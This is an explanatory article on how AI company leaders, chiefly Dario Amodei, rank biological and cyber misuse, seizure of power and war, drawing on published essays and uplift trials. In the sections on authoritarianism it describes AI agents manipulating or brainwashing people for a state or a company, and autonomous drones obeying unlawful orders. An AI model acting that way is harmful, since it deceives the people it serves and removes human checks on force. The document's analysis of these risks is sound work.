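# How the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank AI misuse, authoritarian power and war

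## The leaders, the dangers they compare, and how to read a ranking

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three leading Western developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They build the large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their leaders have publicly warned for years that the technology could lead to catastrophe, either because AI escapes human control or because it follows the instructions of a terrorist, a dictator or a general.

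How the leaders rank these dangers matters because governments listen to them when deciding what to regulate. A ranking also invites suspicion when a chief executive's worst fear is a danger that the company's product guards against, because the executive has a commercial interest in promoting that fear.

### Who is speaking

Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive. Jack Clark, another co-founder, speaks for the company on some policy questions. He is its Head of Public Benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, through which Anthropic aims to tell the public what it learns while building its systems. He was previously OpenAI's policy director, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

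Anthropic's main customers are businesses, and it sells no advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic owes these companies at least $269 billion for computing. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $93.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The new shareholders did not get control, because the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's prospectus for the sale, *Form S-1* (2026).

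Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, is its president and runs product strategy, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Brockman had taken on wider operating duties while the company expanded its sales to businesses and prepared to list its shares. OpenAI's customers are consumers, developers, businesses and governments, and its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 9 million paying business users. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that in October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors the remaining 47%. These figures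 predate the $110 billion of new investment from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon that OpenAI announced in February 2026.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, are both co-founders of the original DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people can. Google owns the laboratory outright, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company that earns most of its money from advertising. Hassabis called the laboratory the "engine room of Google" in a conversation with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, according to a machine-made transcript published by the World Economic Forum. Its models reach people through Google's products. Unlike Amodei and Altman, who answer for everything their companies sign, Hassabis runs one part of a company whose contracts other executives can sign.

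The three companies' interests also overlap. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google competes with Anthropic and also finances it. The terms let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

### Four dangers that run into each other

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses a thought experiment to separate the dangers. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a "country of geniuses" appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The country has 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, who think and act many times faster than everyone else. They represent "powerful AI", his term for AI that surpasses leading human experts in most fields, works on its own for long periods and runs in millions of copies.

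The adviser would first want to know the country's aims. If it has hostile aims that nobody gave it, the danger is *misalignment*, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The catastrophic case is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct the system. If the geniuses instead follow instructions, they are like mercenaries, and the danger depends on who hires them.

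*Misuse* broadly means any deliberate use of obedient AI to cause harm. The word is more useful in a narrower sense, for individuals and small groups who use AI to cause mass destruction. The standard example is a terrorist's engineered virus. *Seizure of power* means that a government, a company or a small group uses AI to gain or keep control that others cannot check or reverse. "Concentration of power" includes this as well as control that gathers in few hands through ordinary competition, without a coup or a crime. *War between states* here means armed conflict between governments that AI helps to start or decide. Amodei's list has no separate heading for it and includes military conquest under other headings.

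One example shows why. A government has powerful AI design a fleet of armed drones, speed up their manufacture and coordinate them in flight, then sends them to conquer a neighbour. The AI obeys throughout, so this is not misalignment. People have used it on purpose to kill, which is misuse in the loose sense. Two states are fighting, which is war. If the invader wins and keeps the drones there to police the population, it also gains control that the population cannot throw off. Amodei thinks one swarm could both beat any army abroad and suppress dissent at home, and he discusses it under seizure of power. Another speaker might describe the same drones as a threat to peace, and would then seem to rank war higher than Amodei does, though both fear the same event. Comparisons therefore have to go by the harm a speaker dwells on, whether the deaths, the fighting or the lasting control, and not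 by the weapon alone.

### The sentence they all signed

Leaders of all three companies have endorsed one ranking in common. The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg were among the more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

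This is a loose ranking of priorities. It places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a thing to work on, without claiming that it is as likely or as deadly as either. The publicity on the same day went further. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's article described it as "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

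The signatories also left open which AI danger they had in mind. Extinction might come from a misaligned system, a virus that a terrorist made with AI's help, or a nuclear war that AI helped to start. In the last two cases, AI would cause extinction through the same dangers that the sentence compares it with. The wording does not cover a permanent dictatorship, which would leave most people alive. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, contrasted "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" with the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. That suggests misalignment was the organiser's main concern, but the company heads signed only the sentence. According to the news site techyes, the drafters kept it short to avoid disagreement among the signatories. The three chief executives could sign it while holding quite different views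 about how AI might cause extinction.

### Worse, likelier, sooner, harder to stop

A speaker who calls one danger the greatest may be comparing how much harm each would do, how likely it is, how soon it could arrive, or how much anyone can do about it. The same person can sincerely rank the dangers differently on each measure.

Amodei ranks biological weapons and cyberattacks differently depending on the measure. He considers biological weapons more severe, since a cyberattack is much less likely to kill people and could not kill them on the same scale. He treats cyberattacks as nearer, because AI-led ones have already happened. He is also more hopeful about defending computers, where protection might keep pace with attack, than about stopping disease, which spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people. He calls a major biological attack a serious risk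 over a span of years, but he warns near the start of the essay that nothing in it is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Quoting the essay as a forecast of which catastrophe will probably happen therefore disregards his warning.

A leader's policy requests reflect both how bad a danger seems and how much a government could do about it. At Davos, Hassabis called the technical side of AI safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", and worried that competing projects would race each other and leave too little of either. Someone who thinks this way might regard loss of control as the worst outcome and still spend most of a speech on international cooperation, because a speech could make a difference there.

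A ranking is *explicit* when the speaker says that one danger is worse, more likely or more urgent than another, as Amodei does when he writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about". A ranking is *implied* when a listener has to infer it from what the speaker mentions first, dwells on, asks for in policy or leaves out. Implied rankings are much weaker evidence, and the order of a list is perhaps the weakest of them. At Davos, Amodei listed loss of control, misuse by individuals, misuse by states and economic disruption, and put last whatever "we haven't thought of", which he said might in many cases be the hardest thing to deal with. The essay also discusses terrorists before governments, although Amodei rates the seizure of power as probably the greater worry.

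The kind of source also matters. A signed essay is the best place to find an explicit ranking, because the author picks the topics and has time to weigh the words. It shows the position the author wants to hold in public, which may not be everything the author thinks. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) judged Amodei's essay to be as much a marketing message as a call to action, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere. Testimony to a legislature has legal weight, since lying to the US Congress is a crime, but it would be hard to prove that a witness lied about how worried they were. Legislators also choose the questions that witnesses answer.

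That last problem is worse in interviews. The moderator at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked about timelines, the race between companies, jobs and China before getting to "all-powerful malign AI" near the end of the session. The time spent on each topic therefore reflects her priorities more than her guests'. Interviews are useful for their unrehearsed answers, especially when the interviewer asks the speaker to choose between dangers.

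A company's safety rules commit it to spending money and sometimes to delaying a product, so they are better evidence than talk that it takes a danger seriously. But many people write these rules, not only the leader, and a danger may be missing because nobody knows how to test a model for it. A company's actions require the largest sacrifices but are the hardest to interpret. It may turn down a contract out of principle, out of fear for its reputation, or because its engineers threaten to leave, and outsiders can't tell which.

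### What self-interest would predict

The suspicion that leaders rank dangers to suit their companies is useful only if evidence could disprove it. It leads to three predictions.

If self-interest shapes which dangers leaders stress, they will tend to stress those whose remedies help their own company. Such remedies include safeguards it already sells, rules its rivals would struggle to meet, and limits on foreign competitors. Amodei's demand that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China fits this pattern, since a ban would hold back Chinese developers. But that would also benefit OpenAI and Google, so if self-interest were the only explanation, we would expect Altman and Hassabis to ask for the ban about as strongly.

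Leaders are also likely to change their emphasis when their customers or regulators change. For instance, a company that begins to supply armed forces may say less about military uses of AI, or start to talk about the enemy's uses instead of its client's. The main way to check this is to compare the dates of statements and deals.

We would also expect leaders to avoid warnings that cost them money. Two facts in Amodei's essay count against this prediction, though neither is decisive. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He also includes AI companies among the actors to fear, while admitting that this is "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. But Amodei suggests that the time for legislation on biological risks may be near, and a law requiring such filters would impose the same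 cost on Anthropic's rivals. A warning about AI companies in general costs Anthropic little unless it leads to a rule.

A leader's warning is better evidence of sincerity when it hurts the company than when it helps. A sincere leader and a cynical one would both give a warning that helps the company, so it is weak evidence of whether a leader is sincere.

Even a perfect match between leaders' rankings and their interests could have other explanations. For example, a leader's beliefs may have come first and shaped the choice of business. Kahn notes that many of the steps Anthropic took to prevent catastrophe also made its models more reliable and controllable, which corporate customers want. A founder who built a company around a fear of misaligned or dangerous AI, then found that caution sold well, would look from outside exactly like one who adopted the fear to boost sales. Only statements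 made before the company had customers can help tell the two apart.

Another explanation is that leaders adjust what they say to the audience without changing their minds. This is hard to judge from Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a commentator who follows AI risk, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as normal as possible for investors. Yet Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, was struck that the same prospectus names "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at all. Companies have a legal motive to list whatever might go wrong, since shareholders can sue over undisclosed risks. So the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders are worried, and its brevity is only slightly better evidence that they aren't.

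Finally, a leader's tone may change because the facts have changed. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons, and that the company tightened its safeguards as a result. A leader who talks more about biology after a finding like that may just be responding to it. If the change of tone comes weeks after a test result and a year before any new contract or law, new evidence is the better explanation. If they all come within a few months of each other, as they often do in this industry, the timing can't show which explanation is right.

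## Amodei's essays on biological weapons and cyberattacks

Amodei opens the second section of *The Adolescence of Technology* by asking the reader to suppose that AI systems do what people want and that anyone can rent a genius for any task. He then writes that biology worries him most "by far". In this remark he ranks biological weapons above the other ways a small group might cause mass destruction, such as cyberattacks and chemical or nuclear weapons. The ranking doesn't cover loss of control, and he thinks the seizure of power is probably a larger worry than biological weapons.

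### Motive and ability

Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability. Amodei draws on the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could give individuals destructive power that used to require rare materials and large facilities.

Few people today have both the motive and the ability to make and release a plague, and Amodei suspects that people with one are less likely to have the other. Someone with the ability probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to murder strangers.

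There are exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of them used a contagious agent. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to produce Ebola under Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University.

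Amodei warns that AI could give a "disturbed loner", who has the motive but not the ability, the skill of a virologist without the virologist's reasons for restraint. He has in mind something like technical support, in which a model guides an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months and works out what went wrong at each failure. He therefore gives little weight to cases where someone tricks a model into revealing a single fact, such as a virus's genome.

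Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view. He replies that if attacks are hard, the people who succeed at them must be capable, even if most people with the motive are not. The logic is sound, but it means that the record of past attackers can't confirm his view. He relies instead on a comparison with school shootings, which take little skill and which unskilled people do commit.

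Finally, Amodei thinks that many people may have the motive, and that if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

### How small chances add up

Amodei gives no figures for this step, so the numbers here are invented to show how it works. Suppose a million people want to kill on a vast scale, and one in 20,000 of them makes a serious attempt each year. That gives 50 attempts a year, or 250 over five years. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

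The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, where *s* is the chance that each attempt succeeds and *n* is the number of attempts. Here that is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%, even though any one person's chance of carrying out an attack in a given year is only 1 in 20 million. The result changes enormously with *s*:

| Chance that each attempt succeeds (invented) | Chance of at least one success in 250 attempts |
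|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% |

As long as the overall risk is small, it roughly doubles if the number of people, the share who try or the chance of success doubles. The conclusion depends most on the chance of success, because that is the hardest of the three to estimate and the one AI is supposed to change. Past violence gives some idea of how many people attempt mass murder, but no amateur is known to have built a pandemic virus, so a guess about the success rate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

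Amodei estimates that AI may already double or triple the chance of success. Tripling a chance of 1 in 100,000 leaves the five-year risk below 1%, but tripling a chance of 1 in 1,000 raises the five-year risk from 22% to 53%.

The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. They might not if all the attackers relied on the same few models and those models made the same mistake. Then 250 attempts would be little more dangerous than one, until a new model corrected the mistake for all the attackers at once.

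### Why biology comes before cyberattacks

Amodei's two reasons for putting cyberattacks lower are fewer deaths and better prospects for defence.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the difference in deaths to contagion, which it also gives as one of the reasons the company started with biology. It adds that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment have made the materials easier to get.

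Amodei's most extreme case is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so the organisms could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. He says AI might help someone make them, but only if it were far more capable than today's. He accepts that the risk may seem unlikely but includes it because the possible harm is so large.

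A case from after the essay illustrates the advantage for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser with no human help after the first prompt, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). Anthropic reported that it had already found thousands of these flaws, and offered it only to participants in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Defenders could use the model to find a flaw before an attacker did, then send the repair to every affected machine faster than anyone could distribute a vaccine.

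This advantage depends on defenders getting the best model first. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that a country with the most powerful AI could overwhelm others' computer defences even if the technology favours neither attackers nor defenders. His optimism about cyber defence therefore applies better to attacks by criminals and small groups than to attacks by a state that leads in AI.

### What sceptics say

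Amodei disputes the claim, made by sceptics in 2023, that chatbots offered nothing that wasn't already on Google. He says that genomes are freely available but certain key steps and much practical know-how are not, and that by the end of 2023 models "clearly" beat Google on some steps.

Controlled trials from the period give Amodei little support. In one 2024 trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), teams planning biological attacks with AI and the web did not do significantly better than teams with the web alone. Anthropic's own 2024 trial of Claude 3, with 30 experts, showed no significant gain either. Amodei may still be right, because a model could help with a few steps without noticeably improving a whole plan, but the sceptics of 2023 had better evidence than he acknowledges.

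Others argue that society could block biological weapons at a different point, by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Amodei supports such a law, but notes that the United States has no federal requirement and that in an MIT study 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He would want safeguards on AI models even if screening were compulsory. His evidence shows that the danger exists now, but it doesn't show that AI safeguards should come first, because effective screening would make every attempt harder, including attempts by people using models without safeguards.

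Amodei says the best objection is that few people would bother to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and lacks the military style that appeals to many violent people. It would also take months, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience. He adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting later, although no new technology caused the change.

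Amodei still thinks this is "very flimsy protection". Fashions can change again, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown patience. Even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible. The disagreement is about how many people would attempt an attack, and nobody has good evidence on that.

In September 2026, Anthropic described five instances of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). The scientists were already trained, so these cases are only slight evidence of what untrained people acting alone would do.

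### Do models double or triple the chance of success?

The remaining objection is that models can explain the theory but can't help anyone through the whole process of getting a weapon. Amodei answers with the mid-2025 estimate that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

He doesn't say which of Anthropic's measurements the estimate rests on. The most likely candidate is a set of planning exercises that Anthropic described in September 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the gains as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70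 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

If these are the figures behind Amodei's estimate, "likelihood of success" is too strong a phrase. Experts scored written plans, and a plan that scores two and a half times as high is not two and a half times as likely to work, because one critical mistake can ruin a plan that is otherwise good. Anthropic itself called such exercises "imperfect proxies" for the real world. It also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people doing fairly basic tasks, and saw no sign that AI helped.

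Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger test in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or both the internet and AI models (77 people). Participants spent eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless.

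Nobody taught them how to do it, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI users tended to get further through the individual steps. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

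Combining results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated that it made finishing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. So a doubling remains possible, but a tripling looks unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

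So few people finished that it is hard to conclude much more. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because it gave participants a working laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks. But it may understate the danger in other ways, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

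Anthropic helped pay for the trial through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The results came out a month after Amodei's January essay, so he can't be blamed for omitting them. In his June essay, he returns to biological risk but doesn't discuss the results.

The result surprised forecasters too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a group of 77 specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

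The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median rose only to 0.7%. That seems reasonable, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and the estimate includes accidental outbreaks.

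### Why the models helped so little

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from the participants' notebooks and conversations that the models often gave bad advice, which was one cause of the trial's result. The result is also commonly explained by tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by practice. If laboratory work depends on that skill, better chatbots might not help novices much.

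An analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND focused on choosing the right DNA fragments from a set of 17, a step that takes no manual skill. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong assembly method. Only 29 had any chance of succeeding in the lab, and 12 of them (41%) did.

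That figure may be too encouraging, because people who chose the right fragments may have been more capable in general. But the models' mistakes caused part of what looked like a lack of practical skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills anyway.

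Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Other recent trials measure work on paper or on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The newest trial, from November 2026, is less informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says participants had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus using either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. Both groups had AI, so it also couldn't show how much AI helps compared with using the internet alone.

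People with some training also appear to gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which biology PhD graduates used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every plan they produced had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible plans. The company concluded that the model was a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the model's successor, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

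This partly conflicts with the argument about motive and ability. Amodei briefly mentions that AI could help experts do greater damage, but his main fear is that it will give expertise to a very large number of people who have none. If trained people benefit most, the number of capable attackers will grow more slowly than he suggests, and the restraints of a scientific career will still apply to many of them. That could change if models become reliable enough that novices don't need to spot their mistakes.

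### Cyber now, biology perhaps next

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that cyber risks are already here, biological risks "may soon follow", and serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind".

Claude Mythos Preview is Amodei's main evidence that the first danger has arrived. He says it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models now matter to national strategy. It also gives some support to his expectation about biology. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill with complex software, so it is reasonable to expect that a more capable general model could become dangerous in other fields too.

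A separate cyber trial shows how quickly reassuring evidence can go out of date. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools to half of 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the gains in completing whole attacks were too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Three months after the trial ended, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself.

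Something similar could happen in biology, and the weak result for novices in 2025 doesn't rule it out. But an AI system can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, whereas somebody still has to get the materials for a virus and keep the cells alive. Mythos Preview is therefore much better evidence about cyberattacks than about how soon biological weapons will follow.

Amodei's view that cyberattacks will come first is consistent with his ranking of biology first in severity. He repeats that January ranking, for the same two reasons, in a footnote to the June essay. On his account, the dangers that arrive later are also more destructive. Elsewhere in the June essay, he says that biological weapons could threaten millions of people and that autonomous misbehaviour could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity itself.

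The order in which Amodei expects the risks to arrive affects what he wants governments to do first. He compares today's leading models to aircraft, which governments test before allowing them to fly. He proposes compulsory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed up those risks. He thinks later models may be more like nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he doesn't want those rules written yet.

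## Amodei's essays on authoritarian states, seizure of power and war

In the third section of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei turns from terrorists to people who would use AI to seize or keep power. He writes that they are more worrying than small groups bent on destruction, "likely substantially more so".

This ranking is easy to miss, because Amodei has just said that biology worries him most "by far". He is comparing biology only with other weapons a small group might use, not with seizure of power. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names biological weapons as the threat that most worries him. He doesn't rank loss of control against either biological weapons or seizure of power.

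In a footnote, Amodei explains why he fears large actors when the risk is a seizure of power and small ones when it is destruction. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the main risk comes from the strongest actors and those closest to the technology. Destruction takes much less strength if an attack is easier to launch than to stop, and there are far more small groups than large ones.

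That doesn't explain why seizure of power should worry us more. Amodei doesn't say whether it would be worse than a man-made plague, more likely, or both, and the rest of the section gives some support to each reading. An AI-backed dictatorship might be almost impossible to overthrow, while even a terrible epidemic would eventually end. He also suggests that such a dictatorship may be the "default outcome" within China, which is a much stronger forecast than any he makes about biological attacks.

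### What AI could do for a dictator

Dictators today need soldiers, police officers and informers, many of whom will refuse some orders. Amodei fears AI-enabled authoritarianism, in which a state uses AI for surveillance, propaganda and force and so needs fewer people willing to obey. He describes four tools that could make this possible.

Amodei's most dramatic example is a swarm of fully autonomous drones that could both win a war and suppress dissent. He imagines millions or billions of them, enough to follow every citizen, with AI steering each drone and a more powerful system coordinating the fleet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that a drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers are more likely to object to.

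Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI surveillance system could probably break into any computer in the world, then read and make sense of all the messages it found. Secret police have always had more recordings than people to listen to them. An AI could go through billions of conversations, list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly, and find pockets of disloyalty before they grow.

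For propaganda, he imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape their opinions. He thinks this could in effect brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that some users already form intense attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while talking to them. This is the weakest of the four cases, because those users may be unusually susceptible and changing the politics of a whole population against its interests is much harder.

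Finally, a ruler could ask AI for strategic advice. Amodei calls such an AI a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. It would help the ruler combine the other tools and might suggest methods that nobody has considered.

Democracies could use some of the same tools to defend themselves, so Amodei doesn't want to ban them all. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He considers domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, and he doubts that existing law is enough to prevent the surveillance. He thinks the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the constitution. That used to matter little because nobody could sort through so many conversations, but AI could use them to work out where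 people's loyalties lie across the whole population.

Amodei's rule is harder to apply to autonomous weapons and strategic advice. Ukraine needs drones, and Taiwan probably would too. Amodei mainly fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. His rule doesn't specify how many people would be enough. In June he proposes more specifically that courts or a legal review panel should be able to switch such weapons off, that designers might train the weapons themselves to respond to legitimate oversight, and that governments should never use them at home, even for policing.

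### Whom he fears, in order

Amodei looks for actors that have the most access to AI, start with the most political power, or have a history of repression. He then lists four such actors "in order of severity".

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first because China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and has an autocratic government that already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He says he has no hostility toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

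Democracies that are competitive in AI come next. They have legal safeguards that normally stop them from turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own people. In the United States, these include the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around such safeguards, and Amodei says some are already eroding in some democracies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but can also be attacked by.

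Amodei ranks them above undemocratic countries, other than China, that host large datacentres. Most of these countries have no company that can build a leading model, but their governments could seize the datacentres and use the AI running there for their own ends. He considers this a lesser danger because controlling the datacentres would not enable these governments to develop better models. He also thinks the datacentres pose little risk unless they are very large.

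Amodei ranks AI companies last. They have the most expertise, control large datacentres and in some cases have hundreds of millions of daily users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what building an AI autocracy would require is illegal or would look highly suspicious. As an example of what a company could do, Amodei says it could brainwash its own customers. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda.

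This order depends on giving a lot of weight to past repression. If access to the best AI mattered most, American companies and the American government would come ahead of the CCP. A record of repression is reasonable evidence of what a government is willing to do. But a democracy whose safeguards failed could quickly become the most dangerous actor on the list, since it would already have the best models.

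Amodei gives companies more attention in June. He compares them with the East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India, and worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. He doesn't give a new ranking, so the added attention is only slight evidence that he now fears companies more.

### War as something an autocracy could win

In these essays, Amodei treats war mainly as a way for an autocracy to extend its power and as a reason to arm democracies. He writes that if one country's military had a "country of geniuses" and its opponents had nothing comparable, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice. In June he wrote that a nation three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

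One objection is that nuclear weapons would deter an invasion. Deterrence works if a country can still destroy its attacker after being attacked. Submarines are important for this because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them all at once.

Amodei isn't confident that nuclear deterrence would hold. He suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Deterrence might also fail even if every weapon still worked. A country could take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Or it could send in drones and bet that the defender would rather lose than start a nuclear war.

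Amodei concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. He doesn't say it will fail, and none of the possibilities he raises shows that it will. The last two are more persuasive than the technical ones because they don't require a breakthrough. Governments already have trouble deciding how to respond to aggression short of a full-scale attack.

Another objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. Drones can shoot down other drones, and AI can repair software as well as break into it. Amodei replies that these defences require AI about as powerful as the attacker's, so the outcome depends on the balance of power. He doubts that a balance would last, because each generation of AI can help to build the next, and a country that took the lead might pull further ahead.

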